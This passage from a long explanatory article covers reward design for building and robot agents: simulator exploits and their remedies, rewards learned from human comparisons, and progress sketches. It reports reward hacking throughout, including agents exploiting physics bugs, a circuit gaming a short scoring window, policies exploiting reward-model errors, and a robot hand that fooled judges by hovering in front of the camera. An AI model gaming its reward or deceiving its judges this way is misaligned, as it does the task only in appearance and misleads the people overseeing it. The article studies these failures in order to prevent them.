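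These structures probably stood because the calculation had no time steps, and so no spurious energy to exploit, because the joint strengths came from real bricks, and because the margin could absorb moderate errors. The search was also weak by current standards, and a stronger one might have found flaws that this one missed. The few structures built show that such designs can work in reality, but they are too few to show how often.

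### What each remedy catches

Most of the researchers in these stories noticed something odd and patched the simulator. This takes little effort, but it only deals with exploits that someone has already seen. A program can also log the total energy at each step and flag any increase larger than the work done by the motors. That should catch the twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots. It would probably miss box surfing, because the program would count the agent's push as ordinary motor work.

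Another remedy is to randomise the physics, so that friction, masses and time steps vary between episodes. An exploit that needs an exact value, such as one particular angle in a corner, works less often and earns less reward. But randomisation can't remove a flaw that is present in every version. Baker and colleagues randomised the walls and boxes, and box surfing appeared anyway. Fewer of the new strategies emerged when they randomised less. They didn't vary the laws of motion, but varying the friction would hardly have helped, since the surfing agent doesn't need grip on the ground. Randomisation also requires more training, because the agent has to cope with many worlds that differ from the real one.

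A second simulator can catch errors specific to the first. Wen and colleagues physically built 150 Lego designs of up to 30 bricks and compared the results with the predictions of three simulators.

| Program | Designs it could assess | Predicted to stand but fell | Predicted to fall but stood | Average time per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrickFEM | 98 | 22 | 0 | 193.9 s |
| StableLego | 150 | 0 | 3 | 0.027 s |
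| BrickSim | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 s |

BrickFEM divides each brick into small deformable elements, which makes it by far the slowest of the three. It also made all of the dangerous errors, so a more detailed second simulator isn't necessarily safer. BrickSim made no errors in 150 designs, but that is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. Those designs were a random sample from a published collection, whereas an agent trained against BrickSim would have millions of attempts to find a design that the simulator gets wrong.

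Two simulators can also share a mistake. If the designer copied the movement rule from hide-and-seek into another physics engine, agents could surf there too. If a Lego design had to stand in both BrickSim and plain MuJoCo, the MuJoCo test would reject sound structures.

Disturbances work well against the balanced post, since a tiny nudge brings it down in about a second. They also reveal structures that are barely stable. They don't help with unbreakable joints, because a glued structure can pass a push test that would snap a real one. The number of simulations also grows quickly, since testing eight directions at three strengths takes 24 simulations for each structure.

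A push test can itself be misleading. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) found that a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of simulated humanoid robots, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. The robots had all started together, so each push hit them at the same point in their stride. When Bora randomised the timing, stronger pushes caused more falls: 3% of walking robots fell at 0.5 metres per second and 47% at 2. A block tower has no stride, but a crane with a swinging load could produce the same false result if every push came at the same point in the swing. Bora also describes a test that reported the largest push the robot survived in any direction, so it showed no problem even though 38% of robots fell when pushed another way.

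Safety margins like the 20% that Funes and Pollack used cover moderate errors in strength or placement, but not a joint with unlimited strength or a car that flies across the gap. They also require extra material and rule out some sound designs. StableLego wrongly rejected three, or 2% of the sample.

Building a design physically avoids the simulator's errors and can also show whether the simulator models motion correctly. Wen and colleagues dropped three Lego models onto a hard table from a height of about 15 bricks. The bookshelf survived, and the bench and the guitar each broke in two. BrickSim correctly predicted all three outcomes and where the breaks occurred. But building is too slow for training, so in practice only a few finished designs can be built.

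Even a physical test measures only certain things for a limited time. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who evolved real electronic circuits to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. The scoring program sampled each signal for 2 milliseconds. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying waves from nearby computers. The waves happened to be steady during the sample, but when the researchers looked at the circuit's output on an oscilloscope, the frequency was fluctuating rapidly.

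## How can people's comparisons replace the formula?

Every reward described so far depends on a designer choosing something to measure. But a person can often tell which of two bridges is better without measuring anything, and a program can use many such comparisons to infer a reward that would explain them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to replace a written reward function with a deep neural network trained on people's comparisons. This network, called a reward model, predicts the reward a person would give. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks.

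### From choices to a reward

At first, the agent acts at random and the reward model's predictions are meaningless. The program cuts recordings of the agent into clips of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. If the person declines, the program discards the pair. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to predict the person's choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the predicted rewards, as it would on rewards from a written formula. The improved policy produces new clips, the person compares some of them, and the cycle repeats.

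To connect choices with rewards, let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A. The model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to get scores from pairwise comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

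The algorithm fits the reward model by minimising

loss = −Σ ln P(the choice the person made)

where the sum runs over all the comparisons so far. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

Suppose a person compares two attempts at the five-block bridge. In one, the agent builds a sound bridge in five moves. In the other, it drops all five blocks into the gap in a heap. The reward model initially predicts a reward of 0.2 for every block, like the crude shaped reward described at the beginning. Both attempts total 1, so the model gives the bridge a 50% chance of being preferred. The person picks the bridge, and the loss for this comparison is −ln 0.5, or 0.69.

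The algorithm can reduce the loss by predicting more reward for the moves in A and less for those in B. With totals of 1.6 and 0.4, the bridge's chance of winning is 77% and the loss is 0.26. With totals of 2.5 and −0.5, the chance is 95% and the loss is 0.05. The heap's total is now negative, so the agent has a reason to build the bridge even though nobody defined what a bridge is. But the model has been trained on only one comparison, and it may well give full reward to a bridge too rough for a toy car until someone compares that bridge with a smoother one.

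People also sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. As a result, no single vote can add more than about 3 to the loss. Otherwise, a mistaken vote for an attempt whose predicted reward is 10 lower than the other's would add 10, and the algorithm would distort the reward model to fit the mistake.

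Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 1 to every step leaves the predictions for equally long clips unchanged, but it can make waiting give more total reward than finishing if the episode ends when the bridge stands. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, but for a different reason. Ending an episode when a robot falls over gives the agent a hint about what the designer wants.

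### A backflip in 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used the method to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in MuJoCo. The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, each involving at most four seconds of video, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

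The backflip was the most prominent early case of an agent learning a physical skill that is easy to recognise but awkward to code. OpenAI reports that its staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same robot, based on how fast it rotates backwards, with adjustments for its height and movement. This function produced a backflip too, but the comparisons took about an hour less and gave a much more elegant result, in the opinion of the people who developed the method. The larger advantage is that the same procedure works for other goals. With 800 comparisons and no new formula, the researchers taught another robot to move forward on one leg.

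They also tested the method on eight standard robot tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent so that it learned from comparisons alone. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. On a four-legged robot, people's comparisons worked better than comparisons computed from the real reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

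People also tend to reward partial progress without anyone writing a rule for it. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that moves at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores. The judges favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices outscored one trained with a standard algorithm on the game's own points.

The comparisons have to continue throughout training. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, when the agent was still playing badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the policy moved into situations that nobody had judged. For a bridge, early clips would mostly show heaps and fallen piers, so judges would learn little from them about what makes a good deck.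 Later comparisons can correct such errors if the judge notices them, but judges can be fooled. OpenAI describes a robot hand that appeared to grasp an object when it was only hovering between the object and the camera.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. On the robot tasks, the reward model also learned much better from comparisons than from exact totals of the real reward, probably because those totals varied widely in size.

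### Building tasks defined in words

Building a house from the large cubic blocks of the video game Minecraft takes several minutes, and it can go wrong in many more ways than a backflip, which takes a moment. Teams in the MineRL BASALT competition built agents for tasks of this kind. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first round, and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, held in 2022.

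The easiest task was to find a cave. The other three involved making something:

- Build a "beautiful waterfall" on a mountainside, then take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so whatever the agent was looking at when it ended the episode counted as the picture.
- Build an animal pen beside a village house, with a gate and at least two animals of a single kind inside.
- Build a new house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, then turn around slowly to show the walls and roof.

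In the last two tasks, the agent also had to leave the village unharmed.

The organisers supplied these descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks, but no reward function. Shah and colleagues chose goals that a program can't easily identify, because designers often face the same problem outside games. For example, a program can count planks, but it can't readily check whether a house matches its neighbours. The teams could use any method, including scripts and imitation.

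To rank the agents, the organisers recorded each one in fixed test worlds. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point and chose the one that did better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned the choices into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the estimate, and it does so by more when the opponent has a high rating or the agent has had few comparisons so far. The organisers then put the tasks on a common scale:

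score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where x is the agent's rating on a task, μ the average rating on that task and σ the spread of the ratings. Without the lower limit of 1, tiny differences would become large ones on any task where all the agents performed alike.

Most Minecraft blocks stay where a player puts them, even with nothing underneath, so a house can have a floating roof. BASALT therefore tests whether an agent can pursue an open-ended goal, but provides almost no evidence of whether it can build a stable structure. *MineCEraft* (2026), which evaluates language models as construction engineers in Minecraft, includes engineering assumptions in the model's instructions and uses rules to grade the results.

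### Scripts beat learned rewards

In 2021, no team made much progress on the house task. All the submissions scored between −0.12 and 0.18 on it, while the best score on the waterfall task was 2.81. The overall winner, KAIROS, combined a navigation policy learned by imitating human players with hand-written routines, and used an image classifier to help choose which routine to run. The second-placed team, obsidian, used only imitation.

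The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons but ran short of time, so it used rules instead of people to choose the better clip. The rules ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones from the same episode. The reward model predicted these choices with more than 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out of its final entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. For example, a reward model can learn to recognise the way a person plays without learning anything about houses. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will improve an agent. The result isn't evidence against real human comparisons, because the team didn't use any.

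For 2022, the organisers gave the teams a better starting point, a model called VPT that could already explore a Minecraft world. Their baseline was a version of VPT that they had trained further to imitate the recordings. They also had two expert players attempt the tasks. The table shows the scores on the three building tasks.

| Task | Random agent | Imitation baseline | KAIROS | GoUp | Two people |
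|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | −1.29 | −0.23 | −0.32 | 1.21 | 1.94 and 2.42 |
| Animal pen | −1.14 | −0.19 | −0.41 | 0.28 | 2.52 and 2.46 |
| House | −1.16 | −0.42 | −0.36 | 1.11 | 2.28 and 2.34 |

GoUp won overall. To build a house, its agent searched for flat ground with an image classifier, levelled the site if necessary, and then ran fixed scripts for the pillars, walls and doors. The team had thus supplied a blueprint for a task that came without one. The judges rated the agent's house far above those of the other agents, the best of which scored 0.04, but well below the houses built by the two people.

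This time, KAIROS learned a reward from human comparisons and combined it with imitation. Another team, KABasalt, took a similar approach. Their average scores across the four tasks were −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the imitation baseline's −0.32, although both did slightly better than the baseline on the house. Comparisons worked well for judging which agent built the better house, but these teams didn't get good builders by training on them.

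The competition wasn't a controlled test of the method, since the entries differed in many other ways. Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with rewards. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out that the baseline agent could process only a short stretch of recent video, which made it hard to carry out long plans such as building a house. Agents have improved a great deal since 2022, so the gap between GoUp and the two people reflects the agents of that time.

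### The parts of a good house

The judges in 2022 answered much more than which player did better. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published 3,049 of their comparisons, along with the answers to a set of more specific questions. For the house, the form asked whether each player had harmed the village. It then asked which player

- chose the better location
- built the structure that seemed most like a house
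- was better at avoiding or removing unnecessary blocks
- made better use of the right types of block
- matched the style of the village better
- built the better-looking house
- seemed more human-like.

Finally, the judge chose an overall winner and explained the choice in at least 100 characters.

A reward formula would need a measurement and a weight for each of these criteria, but the judges didn't have to supply either. In one explanation, a judge preferred a player who had managed to build a house, even though it was made from the wrong blocks. The judge weighed completion against materials without anyone specifying how much each should count.

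The separate answers also reveal faults that a reward of 1 for any waterfall would miss. GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but judges rated it well below them on its choice of location and on the picture it took.

Some of the parts would be dangerous if used alone as rewards. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on everything except avoiding harm, since an agent that achieves nothing also damages little. They also counted right mouse clicks, which roughly track how many blocks a player places, and found around 180 per house. The count can reveal an agent that never builds anything, but they warn against training on such counts because agents could easily exploit them. An agent rewarded for each click would have the same incentive as the one that filled the gap with a heap of blocks.

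The list doesn't fully define a house either. It has no question about whether the house has a usable door or keeps the rain out, although the form for the animal pen includes questions about a gate and gaps in the fence. The question about which structure seemed "most like a house" has to cover what the list omits, and it works only because the judges already know what houses are for.

### Public votes on structures

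Since then, public voting sites have applied the same idea to structures designed by language models. Digital Watch's *AI models compete in Minecraft building contests* describes MC-Bench, a website created by Adi Singh. Models write code that builds a Minecraft structure from a written prompt, and visitors vote for the better of two results before learning which model made which. SourcePulse's *minebench* summarises MineBench, which likewise ranks models by their wins, losses and draws.

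Other sites collect votes on three-dimensional shapes in general. *3D Arena* (2025) reports about 123,000 votes on objects that AI models generated from pictures. It gives the usual reason for voting, that automatic measures miss some of what people care about. *3DCodeBench* (2026) has about 2,500 votes on shapes that 12 models produced by writing code. It ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula and converts the results to chess-style points. The lead of 3 in the bridge example would be about 520 points on that scale.

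The organisers of these sites have had to decide what voters should judge and which answers to allow. *3DCodeBench* tells voters to rotate each object before choosing and to judge only its shape, ignoring colour and material. *3DGen-Bench* (2025) asks for five separate votes on different qualities and lets visitors answer "Both bad". Without that option, a person comparing two bridges that would both collapse has to pick one, and the reward model learns only that the chosen bridge is better, even though it is useless.

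Votes like these take much less time than BASALT's comparisons because nobody has to watch several minutes of play. But the voters see only the finished object, not how an agent would build it, and in Minecraft or on a screen the object doesn't have to support its own weight.

Some researchers have gone back to formulas. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tests agents in the same worlds as BASALT 2022 but, for fairness, replaces the judges with fixed criteria. A waterfall succeeds if the agent places the water and has the waterfall in view at the end. Anyone can apply this rule and get the same answer, which helps when comparing methods, but the rule no longer requires the waterfall to be beautiful. Others continue to train robots on human preferences, as in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

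### One verdict for a whole build

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information. That was enough for the backflip because the clips were short and the answers quick. Judging a pair of houses in the BEDD data took just over six minutes on average, so 900 comparisons would take about 94 hours. When the BASALT organisers retrained the leading entries, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. At the judges' pace, that would cover 96 pairs of houses and leave no time for the other three tasks. A judge who didn't have to fill in a form would be faster, but would still have to watch the videos.

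Many comparisons also end in a draw. Judges called 80% of the pairs equal in 2021, and 44% of the house pairs in 2022. Milani and colleagues note that the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges, which may explain part of the drop. A draw only trains the reward model to give both attempts the same total. If every early attempt at a bridge is a heap and the judge can't rank them, the agent is no better off than with a sparse reward. If judges can see a difference, they can avoid this by favouring the slightly more promising heap, as they did with the cars in Enduro.

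Even a clear choice gives little information about which step mattered, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only total rewards. The sound bridge in the example had a total of 2.5. The reward model could reach this by predicting 0.5 for each of the five moves, or 0.1 for each of the first four and 2.1 for the last. Both fit the person's choice equally well, but the second is nearly a sparse reward.

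More comparisons can show what a person cares about if the attempts differ in only a few ways. If two bridges are identical except for one crooked pier, the pier explains the person's choice. It is harder to tell what explains a choice between two Minecraft houses, which can differ in a hundred blocks, in where they stand, and in what the agent trampled on the way there. People took six and a half minutes on average to build a house, so each comparison covers about 13 minutes of video.

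Shorter clips narrow down what the person is judging, but they remove context. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and they used roughly the shortest clips that people could follow without extra time to work out what was happening. Their agent never got past the first level of the game Q*bert with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. Construction is likely to be even harder to judge from short clips. In the leaning-tower task from *BuilderBench*, a two-second clip might show the gripper setting a spare cube on the table, away from its target. Without seeing the rest of the build, or knowing the solution, a judge can't tell whether the cube is a scaffold or a mistake.

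## How can people judge a structure that is only half built?

A judge who watches a whole attempt can rate the structure's progress at each moment, which gives a learning algorithm much more information than a single verdict at the end. Early in training, nearly every attempt fails. If one bridge in a hundred stands, a yes-or-no verdict carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, because the answer is almost always no. A heap of blocks gets the same verdict as a bridge that lost its last deck block. A judge who rates progress can tell these attempts apart and show when the second one went wrong.

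People seem to find it fairly natural to judge progress on an unfinished task. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 116 participants in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*. In one experiment, people watched five versions of a robot making tea. At each step, one group estimated how complete the task was and another rated the robot's performance, both from 0 to 100. In one version, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. At the end, the average progress estimate was 23, but the average performance rating was 91, presumably because the later movements looked fine. In the four versions with mistakes, progress estimates typically varied by about 16 points between people, and performance ratings by 20 to 28. Estimating progress took no more time or effort than rating performance.

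Someone who understands the plan can also give credit for a scaffold that a distance measure penalises, such as the floor cube that holds up the overhang in the leaning tower.

### Drawing a curve over a recording

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, turned such judgements into a reward for a real robot arm. The annotator moves a cursor through a recording and draws a curve from 0 to 1 to show how close the robot is to finishing the task in each frame. A green band at the top marks frames where the robot has achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. A typical recording lasts 20 seconds and has 200 frames, so one sketch compares up to 19,900 pairs of frames, although neighbouring frames look much the same and most pairs add little.

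Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed on which moments in a recording were better than others, but often disagreed about the scale. One person might draw a half-finished stack at 0.5 and another at 0.7. A reward model trained to reproduce the heights would have to fit both, so the researchers trained theirs mainly on the order. Take two frames, a and b, from the same recording, with sketched values s and predicted rewards r. If s(b) is more than 0.2 above s(a), then

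ranking loss = max(0, r(a) − r(b) + 0.1)

The loss is zero once the model predicts at least 0.1 more for the better frame, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The program ignores pairs of frames that the annotator drew within 0.2 of each other.

Order alone doesn't show when the task is finished, so a second loss handles that:

success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r) if s > 0.85

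success loss = max(0, r − 0.7) if s < 0.85

This loss has ten times the weight of the other, so the curve's absolute height matters only at the boundary between finished and unfinished.

### A bridge with a temporary support

Suppose the ledges from the bridge task now stand 1.2 block-lengths apart, and the finished bridge has to leave the gap clear for a toy boat. Two deck blocks reach out from the ledges and meet in the middle. Each overhangs by 0.6 of its length, so it tips into the gap unless a counterweight sits on its other end. The agent moves one block at a time, so it first stands a spare block in the gap to hold up the deck. After adding the counterweights, it removes this support. Then a counterweight slips off and half the deck falls.

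An annotator might sketch the attempt as follows. The third column counts the deck blocks and counterweights in their final positions, out of four.

| Moment | Sketch | Blocks in place | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is empty | 0.00 | 0 | |
| The temporary support is up | 0.25 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Both deck blocks rest on it | 0.55 | 2 | +0.27 |
| The counterweights are on | 0.70 | 4 | +0.12 |
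| The support is gone and the span stands | 0.95 | 4 | +0.20 |
| A counterweight slips and half the deck falls | 0.40 | 2 | −0.57 |

The deck needs the support to be put up, and the boat needs it to be taken away. The block count gives no credit for either step, while the sketch rises at both.

The six moments make 15 pairs, 12 of which differ by more than 0.2. From those 12, the reward model learns that a gap with a support in it is better than an empty one, that the free-standing span is better than the same span on its support, and that the collapse is worse than the span. It learns nothing directly about adding the counterweights, even though the deck would fall without them, because the annotator raised the curve by only 0.15 for that step.

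Suppose the model predicts 0.60 for the free-standing span and 0.55 for the collapse. The ranking loss for this pair is 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.1, or 0.05. The success loss for the span is 0.3, or 3 after weighting, so training will mostly raise the prediction for the span.

Cabi and colleagues used direct shaping, with the predicted value as the reward at every step, and their episodes didn't end when the robot succeeded. The last column of the table instead shows potential-based shaping, with the sketched values as the potential. It uses a discount factor of 0.95 and treats each row as one move. The agent gains 0.24 for putting up the support and loses 0.57 in the collapse. It also needs a separate reward for a finished bridge, because shaping rewards cancel out over a whole episode.

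### Teaching a robot to stack

Cabi and colleagues used sketches to help label more recordings than people had time to watch. Their archive held about 38,000 recordings, or 193 hours, of a robot arm handling red, green and blue objects. The arm was controlled by people, trained policies or a script that moved it at random. Annotators sketched 894 recordings for the task of lifting the green object and 1,201 for stacking it on the red one. Reward models trained on these sketches then labelled the whole archive, and policies learned from the labelled recordings without running the robot.

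| Test on the real arm | Lift green | Stack green on red |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocks | 80% | 60% |
| More varied objects and positions | 80% | 40% |
| Green objects never seen in training | 50% | 40% |

Each test used only ten starting positions, so the percentages are rough. With 585 sketches, another policy learned to lift a cloth and succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. In a separate experiment, a robot learned to insert a USB key, starting from 100 sketched demonstrations. Annotators added about 65 sketches as it learned, and its success rate rose above 80% within eight hours.

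The first reward models predicted high rewards for some unwanted behaviour, errors that Cabi and colleagues call delusions, and the policies learned to exploit them. Annotators then sketched rewards for recordings of that behaviour, and the researchers retrained the reward model, usually two or three times per task. In the first round of stacking, the agent picked up the green block and dropped it. In the second, it tried to stack the block, and in the third it succeeded. The archive also grew between rounds, so better rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

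The researchers didn't train the same robot on another kind of human feedback, so these results show that sketches can work, but not that they work better than comparisons. Cabi and colleagues also say that sketching doesn't suit every task. Walking, for example, repeats the same movements without getting closer to a finished state.

### Sketching attempts that never happened

If a program can find a delusion, annotators can correct it before any agent acts on it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, did this in a simulated world where an agent collects apples and has to avoid dangers such as the edge of a platform. Contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring the world. The researchers then trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what the agent would see next, and used it as a learned simulator. A contractor spent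 eight hours sketching rewards for 500 clips of random behaviour in this simulator.

For the second round, the program searched for actions with the highest or lowest predicted reward and turned them into 200 new clips, which took two more hours to sketch. If the reward model gives something too high a reward, the search for high rewards is likely to find it. For a bridge, the search might produce a heap of blocks that the model scores as a deck.

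On the platform, the final agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. Rahtz and colleagues also replaced the sketches with three labels: good for eating an apple, unsafe for getting close to danger, and neutral for everything else. The resulting agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an agent eating an apple, so the labels gave very little information about the goal, whereas a sketch could show progress in any clip with an apple in view.

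The contractors had less freedom than Cabi's annotators because they were instructed to base the curve on the distance to the nearest visible apple. The result was close to a distance formula drawn by hand, with the familiar flaw that an agent given this reward at every step would walk up to an apple and stand there, since eating it would make the reward drop. Rahtz and colleagues had to add a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly fell, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

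### Marking progress and regress

An annotator can also skip the curve and mark only the moments when things get better or worse. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected 5.1 million such marks on 364,690 episodes in a simulated house. In each five-minute episode, a person gives instructions in ordinary language and an agent or another person carries them out. Annotators move back and forth through the recording, adding a positive mark when the player gets closer to completing the instruction and a negative mark for a clear mistake or an irrelevant action.

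The researchers chose this method because two open-ended episodes, with different rooms and instructions, are hard to compare. Instead, they compared moments within one episode. Their reward model gives each moment a utility U, based on everything up to that point. If there are only positive marks between two moments, training raises the later utility above the earlier one, using the Bradley–Terry formula. If there are only negative marks, it does the reverse. The program skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

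r = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

In the bridge example, an annotator would make four positive marks and then a negative one for the collapse. These marks give 11 usable pairs, ten among the first five moments and one comparing the collapse with the standing span. Unlike the sketch, they don't directly show whether the half-fallen bridge is better than an empty gap.

Abramson and colleagues started with an agent that imitated people, then continued training it with both imitation and the learned reward. In live tests, the improved agent succeeded in 89% of interactions, which was 93% of the human success rate. On scripted instructions to put one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the agent trained by imitation alone. Another agent, trained on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions people made up.

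Seven of the 162 instructions in the main test set are to build towers, for instance from books or tissue rolls, and others are to arrange objects in rows, triangles or circles. The researchers also ran two rounds of training on towers alone, the first with 55,000 episodes and the second with 66,000 more. The people giving instructions chose which objects to stack and where. The agent improved in each round, and by the second the judges scored it higher than human players. This is good evidence that human judgments can train an agent to build something simple, though the judges only decided whether each attempt succeeded, and nobody tested how hard a knock the towers could withstand.

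Annotators could misjudge a temporary support. They might well mark a spare block in the gap as irrelevant, and removing the support later can look like undoing work. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid an action that people often mark as regress, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal.

### Why elapsed time is a poor substitute

The cheapest progress label needs no annotator at all. In a successful recording that runs from time t₀ to time T, a program can label each moment

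y = (t − t₀) / (T − t₀)

so a frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. Applied to the bridge attempt, with the six moments evenly spaced, this formula would give the collapse a perfect score. Researchers avoid that by using it only on successes, but a model that has only ever seen progress rise can go on predicting a rise while a robot is stuck or has just dropped something.

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, added labels for what happens when things go wrong. They started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592 of them, most of which show failures. The labels cover four kinds of event:

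- In a stall, nothing improves for a while, so predicted progress should stay within 0.02 of its earlier value.
- In a regression with recovery, the robot loses something it had achieved and then restores it. Predictions in between should be lower than both before and after, usually by at least 0.1.
- If the robot makes no further progress before the recording ends, predictions shouldn't rise above the last point of advance.
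- In an unrecovered regression, predictions should stay at least 0.1 below the value before the loss.

The annotator compares the structure with an earlier state and never has to give a percentage. When a bridge collapses, the annotator can easily tell that it is worse off than before, even if it is hard to say whether 40% or 60% of the work remains.

Nie and colleagues combined these event labels with elapsed time, which sets the overall scale. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate during training was 36.7% with the combination, 19.6% with elapsed time alone, and 8.3% with event labels alone. The predictions of the model using only event labels were often in the right order but typically varied by only 0.002 within a recording, so they gave the agent almost no reward to learn from.

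The researchers also tried combining elapsed time with comparisons of whole attempts. The model picked the successful attempt in about 95% of new pairs, but this didn't help it give useful rewards along the way, and the agents trained with it averaged only 19.4%. This is the most direct evidence here that judging moments can teach an agent more than judging outcomes, though it comes from only four tasks.

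On real robots, the reward combined a completion reward with potential-based shaping from the predicted progress. After 30 minutes of training, success averaged 60.0% on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% for the completion reward alone. On three other tasks, including stacking bowls, it averaged 90.0%, compared with 66.7%. None of these tasks involved a structure that needs temporary support.

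Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use a similar idea for assembling toy vehicles. Annotators mark when each step is finished and which stretches went badly, and a program builds the progress curve. If the robot drops a screw during the seventh of nine steps, progress on that step returns to zero, but the six finished steps still count. This assumes that finished steps stay finished, which is reasonable for a toy held together with screws, but in a bridge one slipping counterweight can undo several steps.

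### Disagreement between annotators

Ranking handles differences of scale well. A stricter annotator might sketch the six moments of the bridge attempt at 0, 0.10, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.20. These heights differ from the first annotator's by up to 0.2, but both sketches rank the moments in the same order.

Disagreement about the building order makes judging harder. Someone who mistakes the temporary support for a misplaced block might lower the curve when the support is added and raise it when the support is removed. An annotator who recognizes the support might do the opposite, and the reward model would then train on contradictory sketches of the same event. In Abramson and colleagues' data, most episodes were marked by only one person, so such conflicts would mostly go unnoticed. Rahtz and colleagues looked for bad sketches by training a small reward model and checking the sketches that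 fitted it worst. This method finds careless mistakes, but it could also flag the sketch of the only annotator who understood that the support was temporary.

Nie and colleagues had a person and an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label each recording independently. The person and the model agreed on the main type of event in 87.6% of one set of 8,146 recordings. Reviewers examined 1,370 recordings with conflicts or missing information. They supported the person in 1,079 cases and the model in 230. Most of the others needed changes to both sets of labels.

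Written rules can reduce disagreement among annotators. In *ACAP* (2026), a study of robot control, annotators follow a list of milestones, such as 25% credit for each of four flowers placed in a vase. They can't see which policy made the recording. But a list of milestones is itself partly a formula. If its author didn't think of a temporary support, even careful annotators may give no credit for one.

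### Knowing how it ends

The annotator of the bridge attempt drew the reward for the free-standing span at 0.95. Someone who had already seen the counterweight slip might draw it at 0.60, below both the success threshold and the value for the same span on its support. Removing the support would then lower the agent's reward.

Which sketch is better depends on why the counterweight slipped. If it was badly placed, the span was already about to fall, and knowing the ending let the annotator spot a flaw that wasn't visible in the picture. If the gripper knocked it off, the span was sound, and the lower value penalises a good design for a later accident. A reward model given only a picture of the span can't distinguish these cases. Over many attempts, though, labels made with hindsight would lower its predictions for designs that often fall, which is roughly what a builder would want to know.

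Annotators in these studies could usually see how the recording ended. Cabi's and Abramson's annotators could move freely through it. Nie and colleagues deliberately used later frames, which are needed to distinguish losses that were recovered from those that weren't. But during training, their reward model receives only the current frame and a few earlier ones. None of the researchers seem to have had people judge the same recordings with and without knowing the outcome, so it isn't clear how much hindsight changes the labels or whether it improves the trained agents.

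### What the judgements cost

People can make detailed judgements fairly quickly. Cao and colleagues had 12 annotators label 100 recordings in several ways. Giving progress scores directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and 76% of the results followed the rules without correction. Marking finished steps and bad stretches took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and 90% followed the rules. At that speed, annotating one of the Minecraft houses from the BASALT competition would take about ten minutes, whereas judges needed about six minutes to compare a pair.

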